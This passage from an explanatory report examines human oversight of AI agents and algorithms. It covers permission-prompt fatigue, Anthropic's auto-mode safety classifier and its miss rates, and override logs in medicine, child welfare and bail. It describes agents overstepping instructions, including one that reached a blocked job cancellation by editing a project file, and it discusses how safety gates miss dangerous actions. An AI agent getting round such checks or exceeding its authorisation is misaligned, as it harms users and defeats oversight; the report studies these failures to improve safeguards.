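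Permission prompts also show a command but not its effects, a weakness that closer attention can't fix. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, give the example of an agent that asks to build a project, a routine step that turns source code into a working program. If the project includes a malicious component, the build can quietly read the developer's login keys, but the prompt would look the same as for a harmless build.

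Researchers analysed 290 public reports of agents damaging or leaking files, or of flaws that could let agents do so. In 52 of these, automatic filters contributed to the problem because they assessed the text of commands and missed their effects. The damage was permanent in 40% of the incidents and demonstrated attacks whose outcome was known, and in those cases a review of the finished work would have come too late. These figures describe how agents cause harm, but they can't be used to estimate how often, because people are more likely to post about disasters than near misses.

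Zhong and colleagues' remedy is a file system that holds an agent's changes until the user accepts them. They tested it on 11 tasks with hidden side effects. In eight, the agent saw what its commands had changed and undid the damage. In the other three, the changes stayed on hold and the user could still reject them. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a similar design for single commands, in which the software rolls back any that the approver blocks. Designs like these let the developer review the side effects along with the code. They can't take back a password the agent has already sent to a stranger, so Zhong and colleagues keep permission prompts for access to sensitive files.

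### What approval rates can show

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of plans. Anthropic suggests that many users click through prompts by reflex.

The 97% figure can't establish this on its own, because an approval rate doesn't measure the share of dangerous requests that users refuse. If five of 1,000 requests are dangerous, a developer who refuses those five and 25 harmless ones approves 97%. A developer who refuses 30 at random also approves 97%, but stops only 3% of the dangerous ones on average. Anthropic's earlier article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the approval rate at 93%. The increase since then could mean that users have become less careful or that the agent makes fewer bad requests.

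The contrast with plans is more informative because it shows that users don't approve everything Claude Code proposes. A plan describes the work in ordinary language and arrives before the developer has turned to something else. But plans may also give her more to object to. She may reject one because she has thought of a better approach, while a simple command, such as listing the files in a folder, seldom has a better alternative. The 39% rejection rate also doesn't measure how many bad plans people accept, just as the 97% approval rate doesn't measure how many dangerous commands they approve.

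Software that infers what users want from their approvals can make matters worse. *Hedwig* (2026) describes a coding agent that adjusts how often it checks in. When a simulated user approved 95% of the time, the agent inferred that the user wanted fewer check-ins and stopped asking for approval of low-risk plans, though it still asked about security-sensitive files. If a real user had approved that often because she was tired of prompts, the agent would have removed plan approval for low-risk plans, the kind of gate that Claude Code users seem to take more seriously.

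### One dangerous command

To measure the catch rate directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built test environment. The testers knew the study was evaluating them, but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the text of the prompt had changed, so approving it did no harm.

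Testers refused the dangerous command 13.6% of the time. Auto mode, in which a language-model classifier allows or blocks actions instead of the user, blocked 89% of the same commands. The published counts imply the following breakdown.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

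The testers would have added little to auto mode's protection. They refused only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, so using both would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Testers also did worse in longer sessions. They refused about 17% of dangerous commands early on, but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. This is the best direct evidence of approval fatigue in people who supervise agents. However, each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people, and Anthropic doesn't report whether it timed the command at random. If it didn't, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been those who clicked fastest from the start. The low-prevalence effect probably also contributed to the low catch rate, since each session contained only one planted dangerous command.

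The 13.6% figure may not apply directly to developers at work, because the testers were not working on their own code and had nothing to lose if a command wiped the test environment. Some may have recognised the danger and not cared. But they knew someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful.

The comparison may also overstate the classifier's advantage. Anthropic sells Claude Code and benefits if customers can leave it running for longer. A gate that blocked every command would have scored 100%, and Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands auto mode would have blocked in these sessions. The planted commands were "clearly dangerous", whereas a real agent usually goes wrong by taking a step that looks sensible. Still, a gap of 75 percentage points is too large to be entirely due to these problems, at least for obvious dangers.

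Anthropic's comparison of real sessions is weaker evidence. Its staff used a model to grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that a safety system had flagged for review. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode.

These are percentages of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, with serious harm in 24 in each, and the safety system caught all the harmful ones. If it flagged 380 manual sessions and 1,000 auto mode sessions in total, the rates would be 6.3% and 2.4% even though the two modes were equally safe. Users also chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

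### How the classifier does on harder cases

Auto mode lets the agent read files, and edit those inside the project folder, without a check by the classifier, because developers can review edits later. Most other actions, including commands, go to a fast filter that leans towards blocking. If the filter flags an action, the model checks it again with step-by-step reasoning.

In an earlier test on 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees, the filter alone wrongly blocked 8.5%, and the two stages together wrongly blocked only 0.4%. But on 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions, the two stages together missed 17%, compared with 6.6% for the filter alone. With so few cases, the true miss rate for the two stages could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

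In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. A user who writes "clean up the PR" wants a proposed change tidied, but hasn't said the agent may overwrite the project's shared history.

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, independently tested auto mode on requests of this kind. They wrote 128 prompts asking an agent to cancel computing jobs, delete branches or stored files, or restart services. In each case, the user had authorised some targets but not similar ones alongside them. For example, a request to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" didn't cover a colleague's job with nearly the same name. Another Claude model judged each of the agent's 253 actions against a fixed list of permitted targets. A person checked 50 of these judgments and agreed with 44.

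| Test of auto mode | Dangerous or unauthorised actions | Share missed | Safe actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real cases of overstepping | 52 | 17% | 0.4%, on separate ordinary actions |
| Clearly dangerous commands in the tester study | 1,053 | 11% | Not reported |
| Ambiguous requests, all actions | 142 | 81% | 20% |
| Ambiguous requests, only actions that the classifier saw | 91 | 70% | 32% |

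Ji and colleagues stress that their figures don't contradict Anthropic's, because they designed their tasks to be ambiguous, while Anthropic's cases came from ordinary work. The 81% includes 51 unauthorised file edits that auto mode allowed without consulting the classifier. In one example, the classifier blocked a command to cancel a colleague's job, but the agent could get the same result by deleting the job's entry from a file in the project folder. This route was probably more common in the test than it is elsewhere, because the test included such files and often lacked the usual command.

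Of the actions that reached it, the classifier blocked 30% of the unauthorised ones and 32% of the authorised ones, so overall it didn't distinguish between them. The rates varied widely between tasks. For job cancellations, auto mode blocked 15 of 32 unauthorised actions and 6 of 57 authorised ones. For service restarts, it blocked 1 of 4 unauthorised actions and 13 of 40 authorised ones, partly because the agent retried blocked commands and each retry counted again.

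The classifier lacked information it needed for these decisions because it receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its commands. Anthropic withholds the explanations so that the agent can't use them to influence the classifier into approving something, and the results because they may contain hidden instructions from an attacker. Without this information, the classifier often can't identify whose job is involved. The developer might know at once, but Ji and colleagues didn't test people on the same tasks, so it is unclear whether she would notice one wrong job number in a prompt.

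Anthropic has since given the classifier more information, such as whether a code repository is public and whether a command would discard unsaved work. In a trial with Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, these changes helped cut the classifier's miss rate on artificial attacks from 12% to 7%, so the April results may not hold for the current version.

Auto mode became the default for individual and team subscribers in August 2026, and the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) reports that later releases start interactive sessions in auto mode on every plan. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. In an earlier article, it conceded that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who checks every action carefully.

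A classifier could also decide which actions the user sees. At present, a blocked action usually goes back to the agent, which tries another approach, and the user takes over after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. Ji and colleagues suggest asking the user to confirm some high-risk actions instead of blocking them. Suppose 10 of 10,000 actions are dangerous, and the classifier flags 89% of those and 0.4% of the rest. The user would get about 49 prompts instead of 10,000, and roughly one in five would involve a dangerous action.

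That is a much easier job, but it lets her override the classifier. In the tester study, people approved 800 of the 937 commands that auto mode would have blocked. They might do better with fewer prompts and an explanation of why the classifier flagged each command, but the study didn't test this.

### Reviewing what the agent has done

Even if people are poor at judging single commands, they might be better at judging the finished code. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had a visible defect that made the supplied checks fail in two, and had a silent defect that passed the checks in the other two. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions.

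Participants readily identified the visible failures but fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. This rate can't be compared directly with the testers' 13.6%, because these participants had to produce correct code and could take their time. They rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5 for 79% of the missed defects that had a rating. Asking developers how sure they are would therefore not reveal which work needs a second look.

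Participants rarely missed a defect because they hadn't checked at all. In 65 of the 71 cases, they did something beyond running the supplied checks, but in only 40 did they examine a risk specific to the task. One task was to add up a customer's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example wouldn't necessarily show the problem, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the balance should have been zero and wasn't. Participants produced evidence that could expose the defect in 35 cases, but in five of those they didn't recognise what it meant.

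A visible failure may make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Those 11 cases came from six people, so the result is only suggestive.

Better displays might help people find errors, but the evidence so far is mixed. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company, on an agent that uses a web browser. The agent's display listed every step with screenshots. In the first study, participants asked the agent to compare an aquarium's annual passes with its daily tickets, and ten of twelve completed attempts gave a wrong answer. Six times, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. Only three of those participants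 noticed the estimate.

In the second study, participants judged finished tasks using summaries in different formats. They recognised 39% of wrong answers when the summary was a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% when it was a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between formats, so differences in their difficulty may explain part of the gap. But participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process seemed reasonable. A flowchart draws attention to the sequence of steps, which can be sensible even when it contains a wrong number.

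The third study compared the original display with a new one built around requirements and assumptions. When participants correctly identified an error, they took 230 seconds on average with the new display, compared with 271 with the original. Overall accuracy was 77% compared with 73%, a negligible difference in so small a study. But when participants missed an error, they were more confident with the new display, at 4.8 out of 7 compared with 3.6. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect this was because of the green check marks, which appeared beside each requirement the agent had recorded as met, even if it wasn't.

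### Complacency or better-placed attention

Developers who pay little attention to permission prompts may have become complacent, or they may have learned to focus their attention elsewhere. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% also said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among the other developers, 67% said they did this, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

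The 61% is less alarming than it sounds, because the survey listed seven types of action. The figure would include a developer who approves web searches without close review but studies every destructive command. Developers were least likely to approve an action without close review when it involved reading passwords or other sensitive files (21%), and most likely when it involved using the internet or connected tools (36%), which is a roughly sensible order of priorities.

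Other answers are harder to explain as sensible priorities. Among developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the rest. Developers who worked on safety-critical systems also reported doing this more often than others for six of the seven types. Knowing about the risks evidently doesn't guarantee closer review, although the answers are self-reported and the survey can't show what caused these habits.

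The best evidence that experienced users may direct their attention better comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), which drew on records of millions of Claude Code sessions. According to Wu and colleagues' summary, experienced users approved actions automatically more often than newer users but also interrupted the agent more often. They may have stopped answering every approval prompt and started watching for signs of trouble.

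A user who approves everything automatically sees no prompts to refuse, so she objects mainly by interrupting the agent. If a new user refuses three actions and interrupts once in a session, while an experienced user refuses none and interrupts three times, the experienced user has interrupted more often but made only three objections to the new user's four. A fair comparison would count refusals and interruptions together, and allow for the larger number of actions an agent takes when nobody stops it.

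Interruptions also come too late to prevent some kinds of harm, because a command can delete a folder in less than a second. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers most often stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction (65%). Only 34% stepped in because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. Watching the agent may therefore help keep its work on course but do little to prevent irreversible damage.

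An experiment could tell the two explanations apart by giving new and experienced users harmless versions of the same dangerous actions during their own work. If experienced users have learned where to look, they should stop at least as large a share of these actions as new users do before they take effect, and most of the actions they interrupt should be wrong. If they have become complacent, they should stop a smaller share, especially when nothing on the screen looks unusual.

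The closest existing evidence gives little support to the idea that experience with agents is enough. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, people who often used agents were no better at fixing silent defects than people who seldom did. Python skill mattered more. Beginners fixed 17% of the defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. The defects were also in finished code rather than in commands awaiting approval.

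## What an override log can show

An approval rate can't establish whether a developer stops dangerous commands. An override log can come closer because it also contains her reasons and any known outcomes. An agent's action log, by contrast, lists the commands the agent ran and the files it changed. If the agent deletes a folder, the action log includes the deletion, but not whether the developer approved that command, had approved the whole class of commands a week earlier, or never saw a prompt.

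### What to record

An entry for the dermatologist's mole might look like this.

| Field | Entry | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Output and model version | Melanoma, version 3.2 | Did the errors begin with an update? |
| Confidence shown | Melanoma 98, reliability 11 | Do her rejections follow the scores? |
| What she saw | Photograph and heat map, no patient history | Could she have spotted an error? |
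| Decision | Rejected | How often does she accept and reject? |
| Time taken | 40 seconds | Did she have time to look? |
| Reason | "Photograph is blurred" | Is there a fault that someone can fix? |
| Later outcome | Harmless, after a biopsy | Was she right? |

The software has to save the scores shown on the screen, because a later recalculation may give different ones. Review times are mostly useful when they are very short. Nobody can read a ten-page loan report in four seconds, but a reviewer who takes ten minutes may have spent part of that time on the phone.

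An override log can show how often people reject a system's outputs only if it also records acceptances. If a clinic records only its 30 overrides in a month, the manager can't tell whether the dermatologists rejected 30 outputs out of 60 or out of 6,000.

*Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* reports how clinicians responded to an alert about common anti-inflammatory painkillers for patients whose genes slow the drugs' breakdown. Clinicians accepted the alert 1,479 times and overrode it 882 times, with override rates ranging from 4% in emergency care to 57% in rheumatology. The override rate calculated from the published counts was 60% for patients with an earlier record of taking such drugs and 4% for everyone else. Rheumatologists probably treat many people who already take them, so the difference between departments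 may have little to do with how carefully clinicians read the alert.

Even a logged acceptance can be misleading. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support* found that many physicians changed an order after an alert and then re-entered the original prescription. The researchers counted this as an override if the same patient got the identical prescription within 48 hours. A log entry is similarly misleading when a developer refuses an agent's command and then types it herself.

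The reasons recorded for overrides often give little detail. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, clinicians overrode 742 of 1,243 alerts about high blood pressure in people with kidney disease. The reasons they most often chose from the menu were plans to repeat the measurement, review the chart or discuss the matter with the patient. A hospital could check whether clinicians carried out these plans. The 98 free-text comments were more useful for fixing the alert, since some clinicians wrote that the patient couldn't tolerate the recommended drug or that another doctor was responsible.

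### Why an override rate is ambiguous

Let p be the share of outputs that are right, d the reviewer's catch rate and r the share of correct outputs that she rejects. Then

override rate = (1 − p)d + pr

The log supplies the left-hand side, but very different values on the right can produce it.

| Outputs that are right | Errors caught | Correct outputs rejected | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
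| 98% | 100% | 0% | 2% |
| 80% | 10% | 0% | 2% |
| 60% | 100% | 0% | 40% |
| 95% | 90% | 37% | 40% |

An override rate of 2% could come from a good system with an attentive reviewer, or from a mediocre system whose reviewer misses nine errors in ten. A rate of 40% could come from a bad system, or from a reviewer who rejects a lot of good advice.

Sometimes the system is clearly at fault for an override. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes an alert that tells hospital doctors to verify a patient's home medications. It goes off if they open the medication list before the pharmacists have finished their part, so dismissing it is sensible.

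### Clinicians and drug alerts

Hospitals have studied this problem for decades, because prescribing software interrupts clinicians with warnings about allergies, doses and drug interactions. The clinician can change the order or override the alert. Researchers find out which overrides were justified by asking pharmacists or doctors to compare the clinicians' stated reasons with the patient's chart and medical guidelines.

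Nanji and colleagues (2014) studied 157,483 outpatient alerts in *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients*. According to the National Academy of Medicine's summary of the paper, 53% of the overrides were appropriate. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020) reprint the results by type of alert in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*. The last column below can be calculated from the other two, assuming the overrides that the raters judged were typical.

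| Alert | Overridden | Overrides judged appropriate | Inappropriate overrides per 100 alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient allergy | 77% | 92% | 6 |
| Kidney function | 78% | 12% | 69 |
| Drug interaction | 60% | 12% | 53 |
| Duplicate drug | 29% | 82% | 5 |

Clinicians overrode allergy and kidney alerts almost equally often. Nearly all the allergy overrides were correct, often because the patient had taken the drug before without trouble, but nearly all the kidney overrides were wrong. A hospital that looked only at override rates would miss this difference.

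These judgments of appropriateness are less reliable than they look. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025), a meta-analysis not yet peer reviewed, reports an average override rate of 79.8% for drug-interaction alerts. The share of overrides judged inappropriate ranged from 3.2% to over 90%. Hospitals and alerts differ, but so do the raters' standards, because each research team in Poly and colleagues' review wrote its own. Two raters in the same study usually agreed closely, but they could have been consistently applying a wrong standard. O'Sullivan and colleagues found 44 studies, only five of which examined what happened to patients.

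Researchers also often read a high override rate as evidence of alert fatigue. In *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026) examined 22 systematic reviews and found only three that reported whether overrides were appropriate. They argue that clinicians with alert fatigue would dismiss every type of alert at a similar rate. If the rates differ a lot between types, as they do in the table, clinicians may be misjudging particular risks, and stating those risks more clearly could help more than reducing the number of alerts. Ray and colleagues recommend measuring fatigue as a lasting fall in appropriate responses from an earlier baseline. That seems right, but a hospital can use this measure only if someone keeps judging which responses are appropriate.

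### Outcomes that nobody sees

Raters have to rely on charts and guidelines partly because the outcome of the rejected option is usually missing. *The Selective Labels Problem*, by Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), describes this for bail, where the judge's own decisions determine which outcomes can be observed. The court learns whether a defendant would come back for his hearing only if the judge releases him.

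Suppose a classifier flags 100 moles as melanoma. The dermatologist accepts 80 of the flags and removes those moles, and the laboratory finds cancer in 60 of them. She rejects the other 20 flags and leaves those moles in place, so the laboratory doesn't test them. The classifier was therefore right on between 60 and 80 flags, and her overrides could all have been right or all wrong. Some missed cancers will be discovered later, but a year without harm is only weak evidence that a mole is benign.

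An override log may contain good evidence about one kind of override and almost none about the opposite kind. If a classifier labels a mole harmless and a doctor removes it anyway, a laboratory can examine the tissue and determine whether the label was right. If the classifier labels a mole suspicious and the doctor leaves it in place, there is no tissue to examine.

The 20 rejected moles may not have had cancer as often as removed moles with the same score, because she may have rejected them for a reason the log doesn't contain, such as how they felt to the touch. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy, 2022) addresses this problem.

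### Estimating what the log leaves out

Random assignment helps because each reviewer then gets a similar mix of cases. Suppose a clinic randomly gives two dermatologists 1,000 flagged moles each. The first removes 700 and finds 350 cancers, while the second removes 900 and finds 360. The second removes 200 more moles but finds only ten more cancers, so most of the moles that the second would remove and the first would leave are probably harmless.

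This comparison of a strict and a lenient reviewer assumes that both are equally good at choosing what to remove. If the second dermatologist is worse at this, she may have missed cancers that the first would have removed, and the clinic can learn less from the 200 extra operations than it seems. The bail study below avoids this problem by using many reviewers.

Another method is to have experts re-examine a random sample without knowing what the reviewer decided. The sample has to include accepted outputs, because those contain the missed errors. Suppose reviewers override 500 of 10,000 outputs, and experts judge that 60% of the overrides were right, which makes 300 caught errors. The experts also check 200 of the 9,500 acceptances and find four errors, or 2%, which implies about 190 missed errors overall. Reviewers therefore caught an estimated 300 of 490 errors, a catch rate of 61%. Because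 the estimate of missed errors is based on only four cases, the true share of wrong acceptances could plausibly be anywhere from 0.8% to 5%, and the catch rate from 39% to 80%. The experts can also make the same mistakes as the reviewers, particularly if they see the same misleading summary.

Seeded errors, such as Anthropic's planted commands, avoid the problem of missing outcomes entirely. If a reviewer catches 15 of 20 seeded errors, her measured catch rate is 75%. The Wilson interval, a standard formula for the uncertainty in a proportion q from n cases, is

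[q + z²/2n ± z√(q(1 − q)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

If a reviewer catches 15 of 20 errors, the 95% confidence interval for their true catch rate runs from about 53% to 89%. A colleague who catches 11 of 20 may be just as good. With 60 caught out of 80, the interval narrows to between 65% and 83%.

Reviewers may catch ordinary errors less often than the measured rate, because seeding helps them find the kinds of error planted, as in the letter-search experiments. Seeded errors also don't measure how many correct outputs a reviewer rejects, but a clinic can measure that by including cases where the system's output is known to be correct.

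### Screeners who rejected faulty scores

A software fault once produced something close to seeded errors in real work. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied the child-welfare hotline of Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers decide whether to investigate reports of possible abuse or neglect. From August 2016, a statistical tool used government records to give most reports a risk score from 1 to 20. If the score for the risk that a child would end up living away from home was 18 or more, the software marked the investigation as mandatory, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to close the report.

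The county later discovered that database queries had been returning zeros for some of the records. Most displayed scores were right or nearly right, but some were much too high or too low. The researchers recalculated what each score should have been and compared it with the score on the worker's screen. They could not reproduce the fault for earlier calls, so the study depended on the county's record of the displayed scores.

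The analysis covered 11,802 reports, excluding those that the law required the county to investigate. Workers had not ignored the tool. They investigated 58% of the reports that deserved the mandatory label before the tool arrived and 71% afterwards, while the share of all reports investigated stayed at around 45%.

Workers also did not follow the tool blindly. They overrode the mandatory label, by not investigating, on 34% of all reports that carried it and 43% of those that carried it by mistake.

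Workers were better at spotting scores that were too low. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, and around 30% of the rest. They seem to have chosen well, since social workers who visited the families opened a case for more than half of the reports with understated scores, compared with 15% of the others in that range. Even when the displayed placement score was more than 12 points too low, workers investigated reports that should have had the mandatory label about as often as if the label had been there.

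De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons. Workers heard the call and could open the original records, which still held the correct values. They had also learned to screen calls before the tool existed. The tool displayed no explanation, and the researchers think that a neat list of wrong inputs might have discouraged workers from looking at the originals. These reasons are plausible, but the study couldn't vary the conditions to test them.

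There are two reasons to be cautious about this result. First, workers still investigated most of the families the software had marked by mistake, and below the top scores they showed little sign of noticing when a score was too high. Second, a score counted as wrong if it differed from the tool's corrected score, which is also only a prediction.

### Judges who rejected a working algorithm

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) compares judges' overrides of an algorithm with what defendants did afterward. It covers 37,855 bail cases before 62 judges in a large US city between October 2016 and March 2020. The algorithm rated each defendant's risk of missing court or being arrested again, and recommended detention for about 16% of them. Judges overrode 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain, or 18% overall.

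A judge may override the algorithm simply because she prefers to release more people, or fewer. To separate that preference from skill, the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate:

difference = misconduct rate among those the judge released − misconduct rate if the algorithm had released the same share

If a judge released 80% of her defendants, for example, the algorithm would have released the 80% with the lowest scores. A positive difference means her choices were worse than the algorithm's.

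The second term is subject to the selective-labels problem, because the algorithm would have released some people whom judges kept in jail. Within a given shift, the court assigned cases to judges almost at random, so all the judges faced a similar mix of defendants. The researchers took everyone below a given risk score and plotted each judge's misconduct rate against the share of that group she released. They then extended the trend line to a release rate of 100% to estimate how often the whole group would have offended or missed court. Repeating this at different risk scores gave the algorithm's expected misconduct rate at each judge's release rate.

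The judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points on average, or about 15%. An estimated 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Around 69% of judges would have done better by releasing the same number of defendants at random, although the margin of error on that figure is wide.

Better and weaker judges overrode the algorithm at similar rates and for defendants who looked similar on paper. The better judges seem to have gained their advantage by using information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money problems, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. Weaker judges also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release.

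The main assumption is that the trend line continues to 100%. When the researchers relied less on it, at least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm. Random assignment mattered far more, because without it the same records are compatible with anywhere from 0% to 98% of judges doing worse. The results were similar when the researchers counted only violent offences or weighted each offence by its cost to society. These checks matter because the weaker judges may have been trying to prevent serious crimes rather than missed court dates.

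Skill was fairly stable, since a judge's results in the first half of her cases helped predict her results in the second half. But even with about 600 cases per judge, the estimates were usually too noisy to show how well a particular judge had done. An employer with a few dozen overrides per reviewer cannot reliably rank reviewers by outcomes alone.

The two studies judged overrides by different standards, so their findings on whether people should be able to override an algorithm don't necessarily conflict. De-Arteaga and colleagues asked whether workers rejected faulty scores more often than sound ones. Angelova and colleagues asked whether judges' choices beat a working algorithm. A reviewer can reject faulty advice at a higher rate than sound advice and still do worse than the algorithm, if most of what they reject is sound. The working conditions also differed. The screeners heard the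 call and could search the original records, whereas the bail judges usually decided from a written report before speaking to the defendant.

### Using the log to correct the other features

An organisation can use an override log to re-estimate a system's confidence on the organisation's own cases, decide which outputs need review, and give reviewers feedback. Each use goes wrong if the organisation counts every rejected output as an error and every accepted one as correct.

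If a system labels 1,000 outputs 90% confident and 800 are right, reviewers who catch half the errors and reject 5% of the correct outputs will override 140. A clinic that treats every override as an error and every accepted output as correct will conclude that the system is right 86% of the time. Reviewers who catch a tenth of the errors and reject 1% of the correct outputs will override only 28, raising the apparent accuracy to 97%. Less careful review can therefore make the system look more accurate. If the clinic then displays 97% on the screen, reviewers will have even less reason to check the outputs carefully.

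The earlier formula for the override rate offers a way out. If seeded errors supply the catch rate d, and known correct cases supply the rate of wrong rejections r, the clinic can solve for the true accuracy. With o as the override rate,

p = (d − o)/(d − r)

For the first set of reviewers, this gives (0.50 − 0.14)/(0.50 − 0.05), or 80%. For the second, it gives (0.10 − 0.028)/(0.10 − 0.01), also 80%. The correction works only if reviewers catch real errors as often as seeded ones, and it needs many seeded errors. If the 50% catch rate came from 20 seeded errors, the true accuracy could plausibly lie between 64% and 86%.

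An override log can also mislead a manager who uses it to decide which outputs no longer need review. Suppose each review costs $20, each uncaught error costs $1,000, and reviewers override 1% of the most confident outputs, always rightly. Each review then prevents an average loss of $10, which is less than it costs. A manager who assumes that reviewers catch every error will conclude that 99% of these outputs are right and stop reviewing them. But if reviewers catch only one error in five, 5% of the outputs are wrong, and each unreviewed output carries an expected loss of $50. Raising the catch rate to 60% would prevent an average loss of $30 per review, more than the $20 cost. Once review stops, these outputs produce no more overrides, so the log can't show whether they have got worse. Continuing to review a random sample would provide some evidence.

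Hospitals face the same problem when they reduce their alerts. *Impact of Computerized Physician Order Entry (CPOE) Coupled With Clinical Decision Support* describes a machine-learning model that predicted which alerts clinicians would override, with 91% to 96% accuracy, so that hospitals could remove them. If clinicians override 90% of alerts, a model can reach 90% accuracy by always predicting an override. More seriously, if a hospital applied such a filter to the alerts in Nanji and colleagues' study, it would be about as likely to remove the kidney warnings, which clinicians were usually wrong to dismiss, as the allergy warnings. The review cautions that some of the filtered alerts might be important.

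Feedback to reviewers also needs an independent answer. A dermatologist can learn from a biopsy result or a seeded error she missed. If her manager only tells her that she overrides more than her colleagues, she will probably learn to agree with the system more often, whether or not her overrides were right. An Allegheny County worker judged by override rate would have looked worse for rejecting a faulty score than for accepting it.

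People's decisions can sometimes stand in for missing outcomes. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, propose learning from cases that experts consistently decide the same way, if there is reason to believe the agreement comes from expertise. If every dermatologist in a clinic rejects the classifier's result whenever it mistakes a tattoo for a melanoma, the clinic can safely count those overrides as corrections. But clinicians in Nanji and colleagues' study also dismissed kidney warnings fairly consistently, and the raters thought those dismissals were usually wrong.

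## How recording overrides changes decisions and responsibility

A reviewer who knows that the software records her overrides may check more carefully than one who works unobserved, because she might have to defend her decisions. She may also just agree with the system more often. Many review screens prompt her for a reason only when she overrides, so overriding takes more effort than the single click needed to accept, and it puts her own judgment on record.

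### The price of disagreeing

Suppose the dermatologist believes there is a chance q that the classifier's output is wrong, and cares only about her own time. Overriding costs her 5 minutes to write a reason, plus an hour with her manager if the override turns out to be a mistake. Accepting a wrong output costs her only 20 minutes on average, because some of these errors never come to light and she can say that she followed the system. Her expected costs in minutes are

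accepting: 20q

overriding: 5 + 60(1 − q)

She is better off overriding only if q is above 65/80, or about 81%. If she is 70% sure that the output is wrong, she is still better off accepting it.

Her patients would want her to override at a much lower q. If accepting an error does five times as much harm as rejecting a correct output, overriding is better whenever q is above one in six, or about 17%.

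The clinic could also ask her to explain a random fifth of her acceptances, chosen after she has decided. The table compares this rule with stricter ones, keeping the effort of overriding the same.

| The clinic's rule | Her expected cost of accepting | She overrides if the chance of an error is above |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons for overrides only | 20q | 81% |
| Reasons for 20% of acceptances too | 1 + 20q | 80% |
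| The same, and an expert checks that 20%, with an hour of explanation for each error | 1 + 28q | 73% |
| Reasons and an expert check for every acceptance | 5 + 60q | 50% |

Asking for reasons alone barely changes the reviewer's incentives, because it adds an average of one minute to each acceptance. The expert check affects them more. Even if wrong acceptances and wrong overrides are penalized equally, she has reason to override only when she thinks the AI is more than 50% likely to be wrong. That threshold falls to 17% only if a wrong acceptance is penalized five times as heavily as a wrong override.

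The example leaves out the reviewer's conscience, which would lower every figure in the last column. It also leaves out the main hope behind sampling, that a reviewer who may have to give a reason will look for one before she clicks.

Discouraging overrides can be the right choice. In the experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), overrides introduced errors more than twice as often as they corrected them. Requiring a written reason mostly deters the overrides that reviewers are least sure about, and many of those may be wrong. But discouraging overrides is dangerous where one missed error does more harm than several needless rejections.

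### Experiments on accountability

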